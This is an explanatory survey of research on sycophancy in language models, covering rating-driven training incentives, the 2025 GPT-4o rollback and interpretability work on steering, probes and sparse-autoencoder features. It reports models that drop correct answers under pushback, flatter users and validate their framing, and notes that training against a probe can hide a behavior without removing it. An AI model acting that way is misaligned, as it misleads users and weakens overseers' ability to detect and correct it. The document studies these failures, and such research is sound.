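# Internal representations behind sycophancy and user modeling in language models

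## What sycophancy is and what a search inside the model would have to find

Sycophancy in a language model is the tendency to put a user's beliefs or wishes ahead of truth or sound judgment. A sycophantic model agrees with users who are wrong, praises mediocre work, or reassures someone who asked for an honest assessment. Researchers have measured the behavior in chatbots since 2022, and some now look inside the models for the computations that produce it.

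For example, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 which country produced the most rice in 2020, and it correctly answered China. When they replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the model apologized, cited data from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, and changed its answer to India. It gave India again when asked for a final answer. The only new information in the challenge was that the user disagreed, since it gave no evidence and named no other country.

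Claude 1.3, another model of that period, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions in the same test. Newer models vary a lot. When Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, had a user suggest a different answer to a factual question, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the suggestion 78% of the time and Claude Opus 5 only 21%. (Half of those suggestions were right, so not every switch was an error.)

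### The forms of sycophancy

Sycophancy covers several behaviors, which may or may not share a cause. *Factual sycophancy*, which some papers call sycophantic agreement, means endorsing a user's false claim even though the model answers correctly when asked neutrally. The rice exchange is an example. The user can state the false belief outright, hint at it through tone, or push back after the model has answered. *Social sycophancy* means excessive validation, hedging or acceptance of the user's framing, often where there is no single correct answer. For example, a user describes a quarrel with a sister, and the model takes it for granted that the sister was being unreasonable. *Sycophantic praise* means exaggerated compliments to the user or about their work.

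Most of the evidence concerns factual sycophancy. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) sorted 70 papers by whether the model defers to the user's position or to the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or indirectly. Forty-four cover models that openly contradict a correct answer to side with a user's error. Only one covers indirect deference to a user's abilities or character, such as lowering the standard for someone's work without saying so.

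Ye and colleagues also asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviors on a scale from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Although 94.3% of the experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, they agreed much less about what it is. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.18, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Unwarranted praise scored 1.74 on average and deferential language 0.21. When the behavior concerned the user's opinions, the ratings hardly depended on whether the model was open or indirect about it.

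These disagreements affect results. Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic of the models tested on SycEval, which measures whether models give in to factual rebuttals, and the least sycophantic of those tested on ELEPHANT, which measures whether models validate users and accept their framing when giving personal advice. Both rankings could be right, so a researcher who finds an internal signal using factual questions has no grounds for calling it a general sycophancy signal until they have tested it on praise and validation.

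### How approval becomes a training signal

A chatbot starts as a model that predicts text. Its developers fine-tune it on example answers, then ask people to compare pairs of its responses and pick the better one. A second model, the *reward model* (Sharma and colleagues call it a preference model), learns to predict those choices. During reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. If raters prefer some responses for a bad reason, the reward model will probably still learn to score such responses highly.

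Sharma and colleagues tested whether raters prefer responses that agree with the user. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset, had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, and fitted a regression to predict which response the rater had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features, though no single feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred.

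They then collected 266 misconceptions and compared persuasive sycophantic answers with truthful ones. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time, probably in part because the bare correction explained nothing. It usually scored the truthful answer higher when that answer explained the user's mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Human raters also tended to prefer the truthful answers, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

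Newer evidence suggests that raters are less to blame. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) scored how far responses in three human preference datasets validated the user. It took the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more validating response and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less validating one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes between two models' answers, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators from five countries. It was often largest where the user was right and agreement was therefore appropriate.

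There were exceptions. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favored the more validating answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators leaned slightly toward the less validating one. So the data contain a signal that rewards sycophancy, but it is inconsistent. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset full of users who are right could also teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward, and that preference optimization can amplify a weak tendency.

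On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because it had made the model more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI had already acknowledged in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

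OpenAI's standard evaluations before the launch looked good, and users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

### A goal or a bundle of habits

Flattery, validation and encouragement all rose together in GPT-4o, but this doesn't establish that the model had acquired a single goal of being liked. People have described sycophancy in terms of such a goal from the start. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) recounts that in 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra described sycophants as people who will do whatever makes you happy in the short term. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the GPT-4o episode uses a definition in which a sycophantic model "single-mindedly" pursues human approval. Most empirical researchers are more careful. Ye and colleagues, for instance, treat sycophancy as a pattern in outputs and assume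 nothing about motive, because they cannot observe one.

A testable version of the strong claim is that the model contains an *approval-seeking computation*, which estimates what a user or rater would approve of and shifts the output towards it, even when that conflicts with what the model represents as true. The alternative is that the model learned separate habits, such as apologizing when challenged and complimenting poems, because raters rewarded each one. These habits would not depend on a shared estimate of approval.

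Training on approval could produce either. According to *shard theory*, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, reward strengthens whichever computations led up to it. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that came just before, such as the decision to tell a joke. Turner made a similar point about artificial agents in *Reward is not the optimization target*, writing that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", which need not come to value the reward itself.

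Under shard theory, when a chatbot gets a high score for an agreeable answer, training strengthens whatever produced that answer. That could be a simple rule like "apologize when challenged". It could also be an estimate of what would please the reader, which the model may have already learned to make from the enormous amount of human conversation it was trained on before raters scored its answers. Shard theory began as an account of human values, and even if it applies to language models, it doesn't tell us which of these training strengthened in a given model.

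The two possibilities should lead to different behavior in unfamiliar cases. If a user writes that a harsh critique would be the kindest thing anyone could do for her, a model with an approval-seeking computation should turn harsh, while one with a habit of praising should keep praising. But "be harsh when asked" could also be a habit, and enough conditional habits would produce the same behavior as approval-seeking on every familiar prompt, which is the main reason to look inside the model.

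It is also unclear whether the approval at stake is the user's or that of the *rater*, the person or model whose judgments supply the training signal. The two are often different. The crowd-workers who judged Sharma and colleagues' answers did not hold the misconceptions. The crowd-workers for the Anthropic dataset chose responses as if they had written the requests, so they were only pretending to be the user. With ChatGPT's thumbs-up button, the user and the rater are the same person. Part of the training signal for Claude 2 came from an AI system's judgments.

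A model could track what this particular user wants to hear, or what a typical rater would have scored highly. These differ when a user insists on a conspiracy theory, since the user would like agreement but a careful rater would give it a low score. A search that looks only for the model's representation of the user could miss a computation that tracks raters' preferences.

### Terms for looking inside a model

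Mechanistic interpretability studies how the internal workings of neural networks relate to their behavior. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field at length. Nearly all the work on sycophancy uses a handful of the field's tools.

Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position a transformer, the standard type of language model, keeps a running vector of typically a few thousand numbers, the *residual stream*. The model consists of a stack of layers, and every layer adds its output to this vector. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the two kinds of component that do the adding. An *attention head* takes information from the current and earlier positions and adds a result to the stream at the current one, so a head could carry "the user thinks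 it's India" forward to the point where the model writes its answer. A *multilayer perceptron* (MLP) works on one position at a time. If *h* is the stream at some position, each layer in effect performs two steps:

*h* ← *h* + (output of the attention heads)

*h* ← *h* + MLP(*h*)

After the last layer, the model converts *h* into a probability for each possible next token. The model's *activations* are the values of *h* and other internal quantities while it runs.

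A *direction* is a vector *v* in this space along which some property of the text or behavior varies. The dot product *v·h* measures how far the current activation lies along it. Researchers commonly find directions by running the model on examples with and without a property and comparing the activations. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin et al., 2026) notes in its summary of the field that a model can hold more such directions than the space has dimensions. Some of them must then overlap, so changing the activation along one may also change it along others.

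In *steering*, the researcher replaces *h* with *h* + *αv* while the model runs, where the number *α* sets the strength of the push. A positive *α* should increase the behavior and a negative *α* should reduce it.

A *probe* is a simple classifier or regression that predicts a property from a model's activations *h*. The usual kind computes a weighted sum *w·h* + *b* and turns it into a probability. The researcher fits *w* and *b* on labeled examples without changing the model. Probing began as a way to find out what information a network's layers contain, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Developers have since adapted it to monitor models for misuse and deception.

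Researchers often report how well a probe works as an *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. For example, 10 sycophantic and 10 honest responses make 100 pairs with one of each. If the probe scores the sycophantic response higher in 85 of them, its AUROC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

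### Five tests for an approval-seeking computation

A high AUROC alone does little to show that a model contains an approval-seeking computation. A researcher would need five kinds of evidence to show this.

1. **It can be read from the activations beyond what the text gives away.** A user who writes "I'm certain it's India" has announced what she wants to hear, and a probe that detects this may only be detecting the words. The remedy is a control classifier that sees nothing but the text. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) includes one based on word frequencies, and it did significantly worse than the probe. If such a control does as well as the probe, then, as *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) puts it for a different kind of probe, the evidence for reading an internal state is gone.

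2. **It causes the behavior.** Activations contain plenty of information that the model never uses. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, compares this to a map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink at the printing works as well as about the streets, though nobody navigates by the ink. On Yetman's account an internal state represents something if it carries the information, the system can exploit that information, and the state plays a causal role in the resulting behavior. For sycophancy this means intervening: strengthening the computation should make the model cave in more often, and removing it should make the model hold its ground.

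3. **It is specific to sycophancy.** An intervention might stop a model from agreeing with mistaken users by stopping it from agreeing with anybody. It might also weaken *in-context updating*, the ordinary process of revising an answer in light of information supplied in the conversation. Shapira and colleagues argue that factual sycophancy is a failure within that process. The controls here are users who are right, and claims that come from a textbook or a stranger.

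4. **It responds to what the audience would approve of.** The user is both the source of a claim and the audience for the answer, and Shapira and colleagues separate these roles by varying who will see what the model writes. More generally, a researcher can hold the facts and the claim fixed and change only what would please the reader. An approval-seeking computation should change its output accordingly. A habit of deferring to whatever the prompt asserts should not. Since the audience in training was the rater, it makes sense to vary the rater's tastes as well as the user's.

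5. **Training can remove it without merely hiding it.** If one computation drives the behavior, training it away should reduce sycophancy on kinds of prompt that the training never covered. But training against a probe can also teach the model to encode the same thing in a form that the probe misses, in which case the probe's score falls and the sycophancy stays. The opposite failure is a model that scores well on sycophancy tests because it has become stubborn and rejects good corrections along with bad ones. Checking for both takes a new probe, fitted after the training, and a set of users who deserve to win the argument.

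## Extracting a sycophancy direction and steering with it

Most attempts to find an internal cause of sycophancy start with a single direction in the residual stream, which researchers test by steering. Choosing the examples, layer and steering strength is harder than computing the direction, which takes minutes, and the results depend a lot on those choices.

### The procedure

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) give an unusually complete recipe in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They applied it to three small open models, SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, where B stands for billions of parameters.

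1. **Write contrasting examples.** Each prompt contains a short biography in which the user states an opinion, a question on the same topic, and two possible answers, A and B. Yang and colleagues took 450 such prompts from a 2022 Anthropic dataset. They completed each prompt *p* twice, once with the letter that agrees with the user (*c*⁺) and once with the other letter (*c*⁻).

2. **Record activations.** They ran the model on every completed prompt and saved the residual stream at the answer letter, after every layer. The letter is the only token that differs between the two versions.

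3. **Subtract the means.** If *a*(*p*, *c*) is the saved activation at some layer and *N* is the number of prompts, the direction at that layer is

   *v* = (1/*N*) Σ [*a*(*p*, *c*⁺) − *a*(*p*, *c*⁻)]

   This equals the average sycophantic activation minus the average non-sycophantic one, which is why researchers call it a *difference-in-means* direction.

4. **Choose a layer.** Yang and colleagues tried the next two steps at every layer, using 300 fresh prompts. They kept the layer at which steering could move the answers furthest, counting both directions. This was layer 15 in SmolLM3, 13 in OLMo 3 and 12 in Tülu 3.

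5. **Add the vector.** At every token position they replaced the activation *h* with

   *h* + *ασu*

Here *u* is *v* divided by its length, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the saved activations along *u*. Measuring *α* in standard deviations makes steering strengths comparable across layers and models.

6. **Measure behavior and coherence.** On the multiple-choice prompts, they measured how much of the probability on the two letters went to the sycophantic one. They also discarded any setting that cut the total probability on A and B to less than half its usual value, since a model that no longer answers with either letter is probably broken. Finally, they steered the models on 20 open-ended prompts from users with plausible but mistaken beliefs, and had GPT-4.1 mini score the responses from 0 to 100 for sycophancy and, separately, for coherence.

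| Model | Sycophancy at *α* = −3 / 0 / +3 | Coherence at *α* = −3 / 0 / +3 |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 16.8 / 23.0 / 49.5 | 91.8 / 91.5 / 89.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 16.2 / 27.2 / 28.0 | 90.8 / 92.5 / 94.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 16.2 / 21.5 / 41.8 | 88.8 / 91.8 / 92.2 |

Adding the vector roughly doubled sycophancy in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 while the text stayed coherent. The evidence that subtracting it reduces sycophancy is weaker. The reductions in those two models were 6.2 and 5.2 points, with standard errors of 4.2 and 3.3, so they could easily be noise. Only OLMo 3 showed a clear reduction (11.0 points, with a standard error of 3.2), and adding the vector hardly changed its sycophancy. The models were not very sycophantic on these prompts to begin with, so there was less room to reduce sycophancy than to increase it.

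### A worked example

Suppose the residual stream had two dimensions instead of thousands, and the researcher had written only two prompts.

| | Sycophantic answer | Honest answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | (5, 6) | (1, 3) | (4, 3) |
| Prompt 2 | (2, 9) | (0, 4) | (2, 5) |
| Mean | (3.5, 7.5) | (0.5, 3.5) | (3, 4) |

The direction *v* is (3, 4). Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so *u* = (0.6, 0.8). The dot products of *u* with the sycophantic activations are 7.8 and 8.4, and with the honest ones 3.0 and 3.2. The standard deviation of these four numbers is about 2.5.

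Now a new user states an opinion, and the activation is (4, 7). Its dot product with *u* is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 7 = 8.0, which is typical of a sycophantic answer. Steering with *α* = −2 gives

(4, 7) − 2 × 2.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4, 7) − (3, 4) = (1, 3)

The new dot product is 3.0, which is typical of an honest answer.

Whether steering changes the model's answer depends on how the later layers use the activation. If they compute the log-odds of agreeing with the user as 0.5*x* + 0.25*y* − 2, steering lowers the log-odds from 1.75 to −0.75, and the probability of agreement from 85% to 32%. If the formula is instead 0.4*x* − 0.3*y* + 1, the log-odds are 0.5 before and after, so steering has no effect on the probability of agreement, even though the direction separates the examples perfectly.

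With an *α* of very large magnitude, such as −10, the activation becomes (−11, −13), which is far from anything in the table. Later layers in a real model have never processed such an input, and they tend to produce nonsense.

### Choosing the contrast

The use of answer letters comes from *contrastive activation addition* (CAA), which *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* introduced (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023; other papers often cite the first author as Rimsky). An earlier method used the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts. CAA averages this difference over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise, and adds the resulting vector only at positions after the user's prompt.

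GPT-4 rated the sycophancy of Llama 2 7B Chat's answers to open-ended questions on a scale that goes up to 10. The average rating was 0.58 without steering, 0.26 when the sycophancy vector was subtracted at layer 13, and 1.26 when it was added. All three averages are low. When a user suggested eating only dessert at every meal, the model called this a great idea with twice the vector added and recommended a balanced diet with twice the vector subtracted.

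The vector came from multiple-choice questions, but it also affected open-ended answers in the expected direction. When Panickssery and colleagues instead fine-tuned the 7B model on the same kind of questions to choose the letters of the sycophantic answers, it learned to choose them, but its sycophancy on open-ended questions fell to zero.

Letters have drawbacks, though, because models encode which letter they have just read, and some strongly prefer one. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, found that Gemma 2 27B was biased toward option A 93% of the time, so they showed every question with its options in both orders. For the same reason, Yang and colleagues made A the agreeing letter in exactly half of their prompts.

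A more important limitation for finding an approval-seeking computation is that both versions of a CAA example have the same prompt. Whatever the model has inferred about the user by the end of the prompt is therefore the same in both and cancels in the subtraction. The versions differ only once the model has committed to an answer, so the direction could capture that the answer matches the user's view but miss an earlier estimate of what the user wants to hear.

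The main alternative is to give the model opposed instructions. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (Runjin Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated pipeline that needs only a trait's name and description. The pipeline generates instructions that encourage the trait and others that discourage it, then collects the model's responses to the same questions under both. It filters the responses, averages the activations over each response's tokens, and subtracts the mean for one set of responses from the mean for the other. Anthropic calls the result a *persona vector*.

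The two kinds of vector capture somewhat different behavior. Anthropic's description defines sycophancy as insincere flattery, while the CAA questions test whether the model adopts the user's opinions. A persona vector may also partly reflect the model following an instruction to play a part.

Researchers can reduce sycophancy with vectors derived from contrasts unrelated to it. Kelkar and colleagues used published vectors for general roles, each computed as the difference between a model playing the role and the same model as its default assistant. In Gemma 2 27B, the "Skeptic" vector lowered the rate of sycophantic answers by 9.6 percentage points, compared with 8.9 for a CAA vector built to reduce sycophancy. The role vectors were almost perpendicular to the CAA vector. Several directions can therefore reduce sycophancy, and finding one that works doesn't establish that the model normally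 uses it.

### What persona vectors change and what they cost

Anthropic tested persona vectors on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Adding the sycophancy vector made the models flatter users. The vector was also active before the models began to respond, so its activation on a prompt could be used to predict how sycophantic the response would be.

The researchers then fine-tuned models on data that induced unwanted traits and used the vectors to counter those traits. Some of the data looked unrelated to the traits, such as a set of wrong answers to math problems that made a model more sycophantic. Subtracting the persona vector from the fine-tuned model reversed the change, but it also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and problem-solving. Adding the vector during fine-tuning instead, which Anthropic calls preventative steering, lowered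 the score little or not at all.

In a separate test of the same Qwen model, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026, *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*) instructed it to be sycophantic and then steered against the instruction. On 64 questions, full steering at layer 20 lowered the average sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7 out of 100. When they instead instructed the model not to be sycophantic, it scored about 23.

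The timing of the intervention probably also matters. A larger test with 300 questions compared the response-based vector with one computed at the end of the prompt. Steering along the prompt vector while the model read the prompt closed 54.5% of the gap between the two instructions. Steering along the response vector while the model wrote its answer closed 21.0%, and doing both closed 74.9%. The two interventions also used different layers, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

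Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu tested how much of the behavior depends on the persona vector by taking activations from a run with the sycophantic instruction and replacing parts of them with values from the matching run with the opposite instruction. Replacing only the component along the persona vector removed 29.7% of the model's shift toward sycophantic answers. Replacing everything except that component removed 48.5%, and replacing the whole state at that layer removed 80.8%. The persona vector therefore partly controls the behavior, but most of what the instruction changes lies outside it.

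Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu scored coherence but ran no capability benchmark. Panickssery and colleagues tested Llama 2 13B Chat on 570 MMLU questions. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 0.63 to 0.58, while adding it gave 0.64. They describe the effects of their vectors on MMLU as insignificant, but the drop came from subtraction, which is what a developer would want to use to reduce sycophancy. Subtracting the vector also slightly improved the model's score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

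### Choosing where to intervene

Published choices of layer vary widely. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) selects the layer whose activations best separate sycophantic from non-sycophantic examples. That was layer 25 for its Qwen and Llama models (AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.85) and layer 20 for Gemma (0.83). The method takes less than an hour on one GPU and requires no steered text. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) steers Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layer 10. It reports that adding the vector only at the latest token of each generation step works better than adding it everywhere, as Yang and colleagues did.

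Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* that steering did not work best where the signal was easiest to read, contrary to what choosing a layer by separability assumes. They asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B questions from TruthfulQA, then challenged each answer with the same "Are you sure?" message Sharma and colleagues used. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it changed from correct to incorrect after the challenge.

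They trained linear probes on the residual stream, on the output of each MLP and on each attention head. Nearly every component contained the signal. In Gemma, the best residual-stream probe was 99.6% accurate and the best MLP probe 97.3%, but only a small set of heads, mostly in the middle layers, reached high accuracy. The labeled examples included the model's second reply, so some probes may simply have detected an apology.

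Genadi and colleagues then steered with the same formula as Yang and colleagues, but used the probes' weight vectors instead of a difference in means. The table gives the percentage of initially correct answers that became incorrect after the challenge.

| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Random direction, attention heads | 45.1 | 42.7 |
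| Random direction, MLP | 42.6 | 44.7 |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2 | 44.2 |
| Probe direction, MLP | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Probe direction, attention heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |

Steering the heads was the only intervention on activations that clearly beat random directions. In Llama, it halved the rate of reversals and left first-answer accuracy almost unchanged (51.8% before, 51.2% after). Steering the MLPs or the residual stream did no better than random noise, despite the nearly perfect probes.

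The result for Gemma is much less certain. Its percentages fit a test set of about 164 questions, which would mean that reversals fell from 35 out of 86 to 31 out of 90. On other question sets, steering with the same heads reduced Gemma's reversals from 52.0% to 44.4% on MMLU, but only from 52.4% to 51.5% on ARC, a set of science questions. Llama's reversals fell by about 5 percentage points on MMLU and 7 on ARC, though on MMLU the plain instruction to stay truthful did slightly better.

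Genadi and colleagues suggest that the heads work better because attention moves information between tokens. The heads with the most accurate probes attended mainly to the user's disagreement and the model's own apology, while other heads spread their attention over the whole conversation. If so, steering the heads weakens the influence of the user's objection on the new answer, which would make the model less sycophantic whether or not it had estimated what the user would approve of.

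### Learned features instead of averages

A direction computed by averaging over examples includes everything that tends to differ between them. If sycophantic responses are also longer and more cheerful, the direction will partly encode length and cheerfulness. *Sparse autoencoders* can split activations into smaller parts before anyone decides which behavior to look for.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million directions, or *features*. For an activation *x*, feature *i* has the strength

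*fᵢ* = max(0, *wᵢ·x* + *bᵢ*)

and the autoencoder approximates *x* as a constant vector plus Σ *fᵢdᵢ*, where *dᵢ* is the direction of feature *i*. Training adjusts the weights to make the approximation accurate, and penalizes large values of *fᵢ* so that most are zero. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any token.

To steer with a feature, researchers *clamp* its strength to a chosen value *k*, which changes the activation to

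*x* + (*k* − *fᵢ*)*dᵢ*

So clamping also adds a vector, but the amount depends on how active the feature already is.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to extravagant praise, such as the line "Your wisdom is unquestionable." When a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses," the normal model replied that the phrase was old and well known. With the feature clamped to five times its highest observed value, the model called the user "an unmatched genius" and predicted that the saying would go down in history.

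The example shows that the model has a direction that can produce flattery. But the feature never reaches five times its maximum in normal use, and it responds to flattery between characters in a film script as well as to an assistant flattering a user. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into the existence of such features, because knowing about lies is different from telling them.

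In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) looked for features that track how sycophantic a response is. They had Llama 3.1 8B write a neutral response to each prompt, then rewrite it three times to be steadily more sycophantic and three times to be steadily less so, giving seven levels from −3 to +3. Out of 65,536 features at layer 19, they kept those whose average strength never fell as the level went from 0 to +3, and those whose average strength never fell as the level went from 0 to −3.

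The levels were unevenly spaced. A judge model rated responses from −10 to +10, and the responses meant to be neutral averaged 6.0. Levels +1, +2 and +3 had nearly the same averages, at 9.7, 9.9 and 9.5. The features' automatic labels were a strange mixture. One described formal honorific greetings in several languages, and another described grandiose claims of power in role-play. A third referred to list markers in German and Russian, and Bohacek and colleagues considered that label inadequate.

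The comparison of steering methods used 50 scenarios and scored each response by the share of three ELEPHANT criteria it met: validating the user, avoiding direct guidance and accepting the user's framing. Lower scores are better.

| Method | Average score ± spread |
|---|---|
| Best anti-sycophancy prompt | 0.33 ± 0.24 |
| Cascading features, best of ten settings | 0.33 ± 0.27 |
| Persona vectors | 0.43 ± 0.21 |
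| Features from ordinary pairs, adding | 0.45 ± 0.26 |
| Features from ordinary pairs, clamping | 0.47 ± 0.30 |

Bohacek and colleagues conclude that graded examples identify better features than simple pairs, but their evidence is thin. Their ten settings scored between 0.33 and 0.48 and averaged 0.40, close to the score for persona vectors, and the spreads are large for 50 scenarios. The best setting only matched a well-written prompt. In the example they present as a success, a user offers a choice between A and B, and the steered model picks neither, rating the issue "more like C."

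### How steering fails

The most obvious failure of steering is incoherent text. When Genadi and colleagues steered several MLP layers at once, a model produced fragments such as "Einstein, but Einstein..." Steering four layers lowered Llama's accuracy on first answers from 51.8% to 41.5%. When Kelkar and colleagues steered Qwen 3 32B too strongly with a role vector, it fell into a loop about "the truth that is the truth."

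Researchers have to choose *α* separately for each model, especially when they don't scale it by the size of the activations. Kelkar and colleagues used a coefficient of 2,000 for the Skeptic vector in Gemma and 200 in Qwen, because Qwen's activations are smaller. They chose these values on a separate set of questions, since picking the best strength on the test questions would exaggerate the result. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) tests strengths from −6 to 30 and sets the usable range for each model by the quality of its text, without using its scores on the sycophancy test. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* keeps only strengths at which at most 10% of answers are unusable.

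A coherence score can miss other damage. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which steers models toward traits such as altruism, uses a judge whose instructions say that a completely incorrect answer can still score 100 for coherence. A model could therefore lose some of its knowledge and keep a perfect score, so a test like MMLU is also necessary.

When steering has little or no effect, the vector may have been added at the wrong layer. Adding the vector to OLMo 3 raised its sycophancy by only 0.8 points. Yang and colleagues suspect the cause was their rule for choosing a layer, which excluded layers where steering moved probability away from both answer letters. The vector increased sycophancy more at layer 15, one of the excluded layers. Steering can also fail when the vector is added too late in the model. Panickssery and colleagues took a vector from layer 13 of Llama 2 7B and added it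 at other layers. It worked at earlier layers, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17, perhaps because the model had already used the relevant information.

Positive and negative values of *α* sometimes shift a model's behavior in the same direction. In Llama 2 13B Chat, the average probability of the sycophantic answer on multiple-choice questions was 0.63 without steering. It fell to 0.56 when Panickssery and colleagues subtracted the vector and to 0.60 when they added it. If they had tested only subtraction, the steering would have appeared to work as intended.

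Steering with a random vector can also reduce sycophancy in some models. Kelkar and colleagues tested ten random vectors on Qwen 3 32B at the same strength as their CAA vector. On average, the random vectors lowered the log-odds of the sycophantic answer by 1.10, with a standard deviation of 0.83 between vectors. The CAA vector lowered the log-odds more than that average, but by less than two standard deviations, so part of its apparent effect on Qwen may not depend on its direction.

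## Checking that the direction is real and specific to sycophancy

A direction that separates sycophantic from honest answers may fit noise in a small set of examples, in which case it will fail on new ones. It may instead capture agreement in general, with true statements as well as false ones. These errors need separate checks, since a direction can pass one and fail the other.

### A direction that fits noise

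In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a direction that predicts whether a model is about to give in. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions, then pushed back with simple doubt, a claim of expertise, an emotional appeal or a statement that everyone else disagreed. The models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 41.8% and 43.1% of these exchanges. The researchers saved the residual stream at the last token before the second answer, so the activations could not contain the model's apology or its new answer.

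Their pilot used 52 exchanges with Qwen, half of which ended in a switch. They computed a difference-in-means direction and tested it on the same exchanges, which gave an AUROC of 0.81. But the score was between 0.7 and 0.8 at every layer, which would be odd for something the model computes at a particular depth. They then collected more data and applied four checks.

1. **Hold out whole questions.** Exchanges about the same question share most of their text, so leaving out one exchange at a time would keep near-copies of it in the training data. Aamir and Bin Adil left out every exchange about a question, computed the direction from the rest, scored the omitted exchanges, and repeated this for each question.

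2. **Shuffle the labels.** They randomly reassigned the labels "switched" and "held firm" within each question and reran the whole procedure, 20 times. The resulting scores show what the method produces when there is nothing to find.

3. **Run a positive control.** They used the same code to look for a direction that certainly exists, the difference between prompts with and without pushback. If this had failed, a null result could have meant that the code was broken.

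4. **Set the pass mark beforehand.** The direction had to reach an AUROC of 0.70 on held-out questions and beat the average shuffled score by two standard deviations. They would test whether it caused the behavior only if it passed.

They also computed the direction from differences between exchanges about the same question, so that it would not simply encode which topics were hard.

| AUROC on the full data | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
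|---|---|---|
| Scored on the training examples | 0.623 | 0.708 |
| Scored on held-out questions, best layer | 0.582 | 0.548 |
| Level to beat, from shuffled labels | 0.574 | 0.581 |
| Positive control, held-out questions | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Neither model's direction passed the check. Llama's did no better than shuffled labels. Qwen's did slightly better, but the comparison probably overstates the difference, because its score of 0.582 is the best of 28 layers, while the shuffled scores average about 0.50, as one would expect from a single layer. The pilot direction scored 0.81 on its own examples but 0.53 on held-out questions.

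The positive control was very easy because a prompt with pushback contains extra text. It shows that the code works, but not that it would detect a faint signal. Aamir and Bin Adil argue that the shuffled scores varied little enough for an AUROC of about 0.62 to have been easy to detect.

### Why few examples in many dimensions look like a signal

The pilot had 52 examples in 1,536 dimensions. With so many more dimensions than examples, a difference in means can separate the examples used to compute it under almost any labeling, because each example contributes to the averages that define the direction.

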